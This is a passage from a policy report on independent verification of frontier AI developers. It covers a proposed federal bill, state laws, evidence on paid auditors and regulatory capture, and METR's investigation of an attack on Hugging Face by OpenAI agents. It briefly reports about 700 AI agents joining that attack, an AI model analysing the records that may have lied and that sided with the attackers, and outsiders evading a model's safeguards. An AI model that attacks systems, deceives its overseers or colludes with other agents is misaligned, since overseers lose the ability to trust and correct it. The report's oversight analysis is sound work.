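The report recommends that Northgate test finished models before its own staff use them, stop letting anyone responsible for a launch date cancel tests, and lower its biology threshold from 20 solved problems to 10.

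Northgate has 14 days to say in writing what it has done or intends to do. By 15 March, it agrees to the first two changes but refuses to lower the threshold, saying that a lower one would catch too many harmless models. Tern then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate. On 22 March, Tern tells Northgate that the response is inadequate.

By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the assessment, Northgate must send the Under Secretary a further report containing its framework, Tern's main findings and Tern's opinion of Northgate's response. It must also publish a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy. But the bill does not require Northgate to publish Tern's opinion, so the public could see that Tern recommended a lower threshold without learning that Northgate had refused.

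Tern's duties continue between the regular reports. If it learns in June that a new version of the model can evade Northgate's filter, and concludes that its March findings no longer hold, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. Northgate then has seven days to answer, and Tern has another seven to judge the answer. The Under Secretary must receive both within 21 days after Northgate receives the report. If Tern finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

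The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. She might do so to check whether Tern's findings hold up, whether Northgate has made the corrections it promised, or what changed after an incident. These assessments could be a useful check on verifiers, especially if a second firm repeated part of the work. But the bill does not require a different firm, so she could ask Tern to confirm its own results.

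### Penalties for process and for substance

Northgate faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for each day the violation continues, if it fails to retain a verifier, denies the verifier access or fails to give a required reply. The same maximum applies if it misleads the government in its report on the assessment. For a developer that only just meets the revenue test, $1 million is more than a fifth of average daily revenue, but it is a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

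The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. Northgate could answer every letter on time, keep its threshold at 20, and receive another unfavourable opinion six months later. The government would know about the disagreement, but the assessment procedure gives it no routine way to make Northgate accept the recommendation.

The bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the government can seek penalties when they don't. That makes it easier to fine Northgate for the cancelled test, which broke its promise to test every new model, than for promising to act only at a dangerously high score.

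The Under Secretary could narrow this gap through the minimum requirements she must write for frameworks. She must also make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though it is unclear whether the phrase refers to developers or only to their verifiers. Much of the bill's effect would depend on these rules, which are due within 180 days of enactment.

### The yearly compliance audit

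Large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks. Very large developers need both this audit and the verifier's assessment. The two have different purposes, and only the assessment requires a licensed firm, but news stories tend to call both "independent audits".

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Large and very large | Very large only |
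| Who does it | An independent auditor with relevant expertise; no licence needed | A licensed verifier |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's protections good enough? |
| How often | Once a year | At least every six months |
| After the report | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The same, plus a written reply to the verifier and a report to the government |

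The auditor describes any material departures from the framework, the developer's reasons for them, and how well the developer's internal controls work. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. Those limits make sense for secret test questions, but they could slow down an auditor who has to compare thousands of pages of logs.

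The two jobs overlap somewhat, because the report that a very large developer sends after an assessment must also include the verifier's view on whether the developer followed its framework. The bill does not forbid the same firm from doing both. Using one firm might save time, but two might catch problems that one would miss, especially if the government compared their answers on compliance.

### Where the bill stands

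The House has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan's redraft would probably start as a new bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the redraft would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The July text has no special provisions for this kind of automated research, though ARI considers the issue urgent enough to need its own reporting rules.

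Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, so Trahan may not need him to pass the bill there. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have at least 56 seats, and the president could veto the bill.

### California, Illinois and Connecticut

In early 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Certification would have given developers an affirmative defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, meaning a developer could defeat the claim by proving that it had the certificate. Lawmakers soon weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut. This was close to Ball's bargain.

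California legislators later dropped the legal protection. They also considered a state commission that would write standards for auditors, but abandoned it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of one later version of the bill, an audit could test a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against state law. The final law defines an audit only as a check of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Verifiers must still show that they know how to assess risks, but the law doesn't give them a standard of acceptable risk to apply.

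Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how firms can apply to become verifiers, what standards they must meet, and how they can lose their status, so California may have no designated verifiers for another year. McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind, but Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent verification organizations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

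SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire a verifier, and they have less reason to hire one now that the legal protection is gone. An audit that follows the state's standards can still be evidence in a lawsuit, but the court decides how much weight to give it. A good report might also reassure business customers. The law may be more useful as preparation for a compulsory system, since the state would already have criteria for verifiers and perhaps a list of approved firms. Carrying out Newsom's November recommendations on independent testing would require something similar.

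California's other new law, AB 1405, deals with auditors more generally. An early draft on LegiPlex applied to audits that other state laws require and set up a fund for auditors' enrolment, which the Government Operations Agency would run. A registry helps the state track who is doing audits, but it doesn't establish that they do them well. SB 813's designation is closer to serving that purpose.

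Illinois's SB 315 requires audits that cover only compliance, like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, a cheaper way to find out whether enough capable verifiers exist.

The FRONTIER Act's original limits on state audit rules would threaten the Illinois audit requirement, but SB 813 would probably survive because it requires nothing of developers. Trahan's redraft would give Illinois a better chance of keeping its audits if they were at least as strict as the federal ones.

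### Outside checks by promise

Some developers have also promised outside checks without waiting for a law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model through its development, a little like the Federal Reserve's examiners at a large bank, although a bank cannot remove the Fed's examiners.

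On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

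Neither promise includes a public standard for evaluators to apply or an accreditor that could reject unsuitable ones. Companies could still make the promises more useful by publishing their contracts with evaluators, including the terms on what evaluators can see, whether they can publish criticism, and who can dismiss them. An evaluator who can attend every meeting but needs permission to report on it would benefit the company most.

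## What happens when developers choose and pay their verifiers?

Under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay the verifiers that examine them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw because it gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. Developers have a reason to pick lenient verifiers, as verifiers will know, because a bad report can delay a launch.

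The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-based fees for compliance auditors doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can still hire someone else next year.

### When leniency pays

Suppose Tern, Northgate's verifier, concludes that Northgate's protections are inadequate. Tern can report this or soften its findings. It expects to earn $50 million from Northgate in future fees, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that Northgate will replace it after an honest report, compared with 10% after a lenient one. An honest report therefore raises Tern's risk of losing the $50 million by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of $20 million.

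Leniency is risky too. Tern's licence is worth $100 million to it, and there is a 10% chance that the accreditor will discover the softened report and revoke the licence, which makes the expected cost $10 million. On average, Tern is $10 million better off being lenient.

In general, leniency pays when:

*increase in the chance of dismissal × future fees > chance of being caught × loss if caught*

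With these invented numbers, the accreditor would have to catch 20% of lenient reports to make honesty as profitable for Tern as leniency. If it could catch only 10%, it would have to threaten Tern with a loss of $200 million, which would require a large fine as well as taking away the licence.

The temptation also depends on how much of the verifier's business comes from one client. If Tern had ten equal clients, Northgate's fees would be worth about $10 million, and a 4% chance of being caught would offset them. But there are so few frontier developers that a verifier might have only two or three clients and could hardly afford to lose one.

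Having many clients doesn't always help, because the people who sign a report may have different incentives from their firm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue and far less than it stood to lose. It collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounts turned out to be false. But the partners who worked on Enron depended heavily on that one client. Tern's senior examiner might also care more about her bonus than about the value of the licence.

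This calculation assumes that Tern cares only about money, can estimate all the probabilities, and doesn't mind risk. It also ignores lawsuits and the effect of the report on other clients. Examiners may have professional pride, and some would refuse to sign a false report at any price. But examiners can also be lenient without meaning to. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that auditors who are close to a client unconsciously read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Such an examiner might give Northgate the benefit of every doubt without ever doing the calculation.

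A verifier's chance of being caught favoring a developer depends on what it is judging. If Tern falsely reported that Northgate had run its second biology test, anyone with the logs could prove it wrong. If Tern accepted a threshold of 20 solved problems when 10 would have been wiser, the accreditor might suspect leniency but would struggle to prove it. Leniency is therefore least risky for the verifier on the adequacy question, where the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers the most discretion.

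### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

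The old system had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report. The regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants in the study. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

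The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years. These plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians from independent engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeating the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

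Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had the technicians back-check some plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the technicians' findings under both systems.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditors | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
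| Back-check readings of soot and dust in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Auditors were especially likely to report a narrow pass, perhaps because a result just under the limit looks less suspicious than a perfect one. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported many more narrow passes than the technicians found.

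The new rules changed how audit firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues checked this by looking at firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it was working under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement also came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so they had the most to fear from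 an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, plants would have had little reason to clean up.

The trial cannot show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment made it impossible for a plant to dismiss an honest auditor. Back-checks made it easier to catch a dishonest one, and higher fees gave auditors more to lose. Together, these changes reduced one side of the inequality and increased the other. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they expected some to do little alone. For example, a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe.

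The trial gives some hints about the effects of the separate parts. In the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, auditors under the new rules already reported more pollution than those under the old rules, so the rest of the package had some effect on its own. Their readings then jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy payments began. Among auditors under the old rules, those who had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate. Only the first-year result comes from the random assignment of plants, so something else might explain the other two. The trial is strong evidence against the old system as a whole, but weaker evidence that central payment without back-checks would fix it.

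An AI verifier is also harder to back-check than a pollution auditor. A technician can put a second probe in the same chimney and should get roughly the same reading. AI test scores depend on the testers' skill and tools, as in Northgate's dispute over scores of 14 and 31, so it can be hard to tell an honest difference from cheating. The researchers in Gujarat also had results from hundreds of plants and could see that suspiciously many fell just below the limit. One verifier's report that one model solved 19 problems against a threshold of 20 is too little data to show such a pattern.

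Policymakers also can't count on competition to keep verifiers honest. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, because drivers wanted to pass and could easily go elsewhere. The study shows how competition can reward leniency, though it was not a randomized trial.

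### Bond ratings

A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government, and a rating agency estimates how likely the borrower is to repay it. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. So for about four years, the two biggest agencies rated many of the same bonds, but the issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

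In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P's conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect higher fees from the issuer or because the bond was of lower quality.

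Comparing ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, such as a general improvement in companies' finances. Still, the evidence comes from a single switch by one agency. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, since issuers may have given S&P better information once they became its customers, or S&P may have been too strict before. But neither possibility explains very well why ratings rose only for the bonds where S&P had most to gain.

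The mortgage crisis of 2007 and 2008 was far more damaging. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. A handful of banks supplied much of the agencies' business, and banks could switch to another agency. The official US inquiry found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them.

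The agencies' bad ratings may have come from error rather than bias caused by fees, since many people with no fees at stake also failed to expect house prices to fall across the country. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that judged the same kind of complex debt securities at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

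The agencies eventually paid for their mistakes but kept their licences. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017, and both are still among the world's largest rating agencies. An accreditor with only two or three AI verifiers could find it just as hard to shut one down, and the verifiers would take that into account.

### Breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to certify its quality system for silicone breast implants. For years PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French government inspectors uncovered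 the fraud in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's highest court, PIP knew about every visit in advance, and TÜV Rheinland never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. The court held that European law did not generally require a notified body to do either unless it had evidence of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it, and PIP's staff did hide the industrial silicone before inspections.

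The case shows that a paid certifier can miss a fraud by doing only what the rules require, not that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud and ignored it to keep its fees. PIP's purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP had bought far too little medical gel for the implants it sold. But a certifier that insisted on reading those records would have cost more and annoyed its client, which could have hired a rival.

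A government inspector did better at the same factory. In 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP, which wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter listing at least 11 breaches of manufacturing rules. This is only one comparison, and the FDA was looking at a different product, but PIP could not replace the FDA with a more lenient inspector.

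Even honest verifiers would miss some frauds. An AI developer could hide evidence more easily than PIP could hide barrels of silicone. It could show a verifier filtered logs, or a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one its staff use. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and the auditor can rule out important deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and that today's best practice reaches only the first.

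### Why some paid certifiers stay reliable

Manufacturers choose and pay certifiers in many industries without constant scandals. UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, tests electrical products for manufacturers, who pay to use its mark. Fire insurers financed its start in Chicago in 1894. UL tests samples, then visits the factory unannounced to check whether the product has changed. It has kept a good reputation for over a century, although nobody has compared it with a differently funded laboratory in a trial like Gujarat's.

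UL has several advantages. When a faulty appliance starts a fire, an investigator can often find the appliance and its label. Retailers avoid products without a trusted mark. Insurers lose money when a certified product burns down a house, so they have a reason to complain about a careless laboratory. These conditions make a careless laboratory more likely to be caught and increase its losses if it is.

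Kosher food is a more surprising case, because consumers cannot taste whether a factory followed Jewish dietary law. Food companies pay private agencies to inspect their ingredients and factories. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton argues in *Kosher* (2013) that American agencies became reliable because consumers are vigilant and the agencies compete on reputation and depend on one another. An agency that certifies a biscuit has to trust whichever agency certified the flavouring, so it has reason to investigate a rival's mistakes. Many inspectors also share consumers' religious commitment, so money is not their only motive.

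Catastrophic AI risks mostly lack these advantages. The biggest problem is that the harm occurs so rarely. Suppose that clients of a careful verifier have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and clients of a careless one have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has about a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 90%. Customers could hardly tell from these records that the careless verifier's clients were four times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year.

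Some AI failures are easier to see than others. Outsiders often find ways around a released model's safeguards, as another company did with Anthropic's Fable 5. If a verifier had just certified those safeguards as hard to evade, its mistake would be public. A verifier therefore risks more by exaggerating the strength of a public model's safeguards than by overlooking a model that only the developer's staff use. Leniency about internal tests or cancelled safety reviews might never come to light.

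Buyers care about some of the same dangers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models. They want models that work as promised and don't carry hidden risks. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model might leak customers' data, but less reason to pay extra for a model that is unlikely to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the victims would probably be other people.

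Insurers could have broader interests than their customers. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. A single homeowner therefore has too little reason to pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever it stops a fire from spreading. Insurers might similarly press AI developers to take more care if the insurers had to pay for the damage those developers caused.

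Insurers are currently poorly placed to judge AI safety. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised protections exist, so they struggle to price the risk. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly learned to price the risk without checking customers' security well enough to reduce it. A catastrophe could also cost more than an insurer can pay, so the insurer might not bear the full loss. Lawmakers could try to change this by requiring insurance, but they couldn't assume that insurers would already be good at judging AI safety.

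### What AI evaluators need from developers

Nobody appears to have run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, so outsiders have to rely largely on what evaluators disclose about their own dealings with developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, discloses more than most. It gets nearly all its income from donations, but does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Brundage's nonprofit, by contrast, has accepted money from current and former employees of those companies, though not from executives, according to Fortune.

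An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to unreleased models and internal records, which developers can usually withhold. It also needs to run the models many times, and METR uses large amounts of free computing credits from developers for this. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had used its stolen credentials over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it for free. One reason METR didn't notice was that its own tests routinely use so many credits.

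*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

METR had more freedom when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but accepted free credits and used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly $22,000 per investigator per day, which must be far more than they earned.

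The money mattered less than OpenAI's control over the investigation. OpenAI decided which dates to cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had asked to add. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved in the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, though OpenAI often provided it and twice invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out.

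OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR did secure a useful safeguard, the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. It stated that OpenAI had not.

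METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its main claims and conclusions.

The incentive is the same as in Tern's case, except that the evaluator risks losing future access instead of future fees. If a harsh report makes developers less likely to cooperate, honesty hurts even an unpaid evaluator. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one of them would leave a large gap in its research. But its donors presumably want honest findings, and a reputation for hiding bad news would also hurt it.

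METR published very unflattering findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so its dependence on OpenAI clearly didn't stop it from reporting the central facts. But readers can't tell what it might have written if it hadn't needed to return to OpenAI, and they have no findings on the questions it agreed not to ask. A developer can protect itself by narrowing an investigation, without getting the investigators to say anything false.

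METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with developers, explains that the need for good relationships also shaped that project. METR gave companies the option of leaving silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and, it admits, sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. Few evaluators publish admissions like these, so METR may look more compromised than others simply because it is more open.

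The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They had about 1,300 very long records of the agents' work, too many to read in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the attackers' point of view uncritically, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. A rival company's model might have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential records leave the company or allow the rival's model onto its own systems.

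More time would have helped, but it would have made the investigation more expensive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. If investigators used credits at the same rate for 250 working days, they would use about $17 million worth, more than CAISI's annual budget. Most examinations would need far less computing, but a verifier that wanted to avoid free credits would still need a lot of money from someone else. If it billed the developer, it would be back in Tern's position.

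## Can government examiners and accreditors be captured too?

A developer can't dismiss a government examiner or withhold its fees. But officials may hope to work for the companies they examine, they get much of their knowledge from those companies, and they answer to politicians whom the companies lobby. An accreditor has the same weaknesses, and if it is lenient, every verifier it supervises could become lenient too.

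### What counts as capture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He rejected the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Companies most want the state to protect them from new competitors. A cash subsidy attracts rivals who then share the money, whereas a licensing rule can keep them out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and he predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

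He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States with longer average rail journeys, where trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. So did states with more trucks on farms and states with better roads. The first two results suggest that interest groups influenced the limits. But one would also expect states with better roads to allow heavier trucks if officials only wanted to protect the roads.

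In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that later writers diagnosed capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. The letter proves only that Olney expected this, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that it happened.

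*What Is Regulatory Capture?* in New Rambler Review quotes a stricter definition from Carpenter and Moss. They count regulation as captured only if it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision therefore doesn't qualify, nor does a long run of them if the industry did nothing to bring it about. People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket measuring it by the purpose of the laws Congress has passed. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

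Officials can serve an industry without expecting any reward. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An examiner who once worked alongside Northgate's safety team might believe its explanation for the cancelled test because she likes and respects them. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admits that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary ideology, since the examiner might just think that strict rules do more harm than good.

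Examiners could become lenient because they hope to work in the industry, depend on it for information, share its outlook, or face political pressure from above. Political pressure counts as capture only when the industry is behind it, since a president may have his own reasons for wanting a developer treated gently or harshly.

### Evidence from bank examiners

State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treat the same bank. The timetable is fixed in advance, so a bank can't arrange to see the state examiner in a bad year. This rules out the objection that some examiners only seem tougher because they get worse banks.

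Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests that they had been making their finances look healthier to state examiners. Leniency seems to have done harm, since banks in states with more lenient examiners failed more often and were less likely to repay government bailout money.

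The study is strong evidence that state examiners were lenient, but much weaker evidence of capture. When the researchers looked for the cause of the leniency, they found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and that some had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An official who spares a weak bank to protect local employment may be making a mistake, but that isn't capture unless the bank or its allies persuaded him to do it.

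Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied job moves more directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using a large collection of public CVs. They found that more examiners left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If examiners were trading leniency for future jobs, one might expect more to leave when enforcement was lax. They think that banks were hiring people who understood the rules, and that strict enforcement made this knowledge more valuable. That would give examiners a reason to make rules complicated, but not to ignore violations. Their data couldn't show whether a particular examiner had been lenient with the bank that later hired her.

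*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This is much better evidence of capture through job prospects than a list of officials who changed employers, although patent examiners work alone far more than bank supervisors do.

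Some evidence suggests that examiners can also come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Staff described colleagues who deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up, and weakened findings until everyone could agree. People interviewed after a disaster can exaggerate such problems, and some of the reluctance to speak up probably came from staff's fear of their own managers.

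### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it collapsed on 10 March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times the average at similar banks, according to the Fed review that Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, published that April. The Fed's examiners had rated the bank's governance deficient in August 2022 and begun drafting an enforcement agreement, but they hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

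Federal Reserve examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, but they underestimated how serious some of them were and did not act with enough urgency. The Fed's review, led by Michael Barr, partly blamed a shortage of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Examiners also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr was criticizing the tenure of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected this account. But the Government Accountability Office separately concluded that the Fed had been too slow to escalate.

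Industry lobbying may also have contributed. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to spare banks like his from stricter rules, and Congress loosened the rules in 2018. Becker sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day his bank failed, but this is weak evidence of capture because directors who come from banks are not allowed to take part in supervision. Applying the lighter rules Congress had asked for does not count as capture under Carpenter's test. But the Fed had discretion to be stricter, and Barr's review criticized it for not using that discretion. Most of the evidence points to understaffing, slow procedures and political choices over which industry had some influence.

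### Scarce experts and a large customer

AI examiners would have fewer potential employers than bank examiners, who can look for work at thousands of banks. An AI examiner who annoys one of about five frontier developers may lose a fifth of her best job prospects. But that developer's rivals might be keen to hire her if she had found a serious flaw there.

Most AI experts already work in the industry. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into private companies, which can pay far more than universities. Government institutes and developers have also hired from each other. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later took a job at Anthropic. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Without recruits from industry, the British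 institute could hardly have tested the newest models as well as it has. An agency that hired nobody who had worked at a developer might be independent but unable to understand what it was examining.

Examiners also need computing power, and Hatheway says nearly 80% of the world's supply for AI is privately owned. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warns that only people with access to the chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. A computing budget would solve part of this problem, and a legal right to enter the company and read its records would solve another part. Examiners would still need Northgate's engineers to explain unfamiliar logs, but they could reduce that dependence if they examined several developers and compared their explanations.

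The government is also a customer of the developers it would examine. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions claims that US forces used AI models in the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander who relies on a model has a reason to object if examiners want to suspend it. This conflict would be especially direct under the American AI Security Act, because the NSA, which would review the models, is part of the Defense Department.

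Being a developer's customer could bias the government against the developer as well as in its favor. Sexton notes that Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down before the government suspended access to Fable 5, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish the company.

### Pressure from the White House

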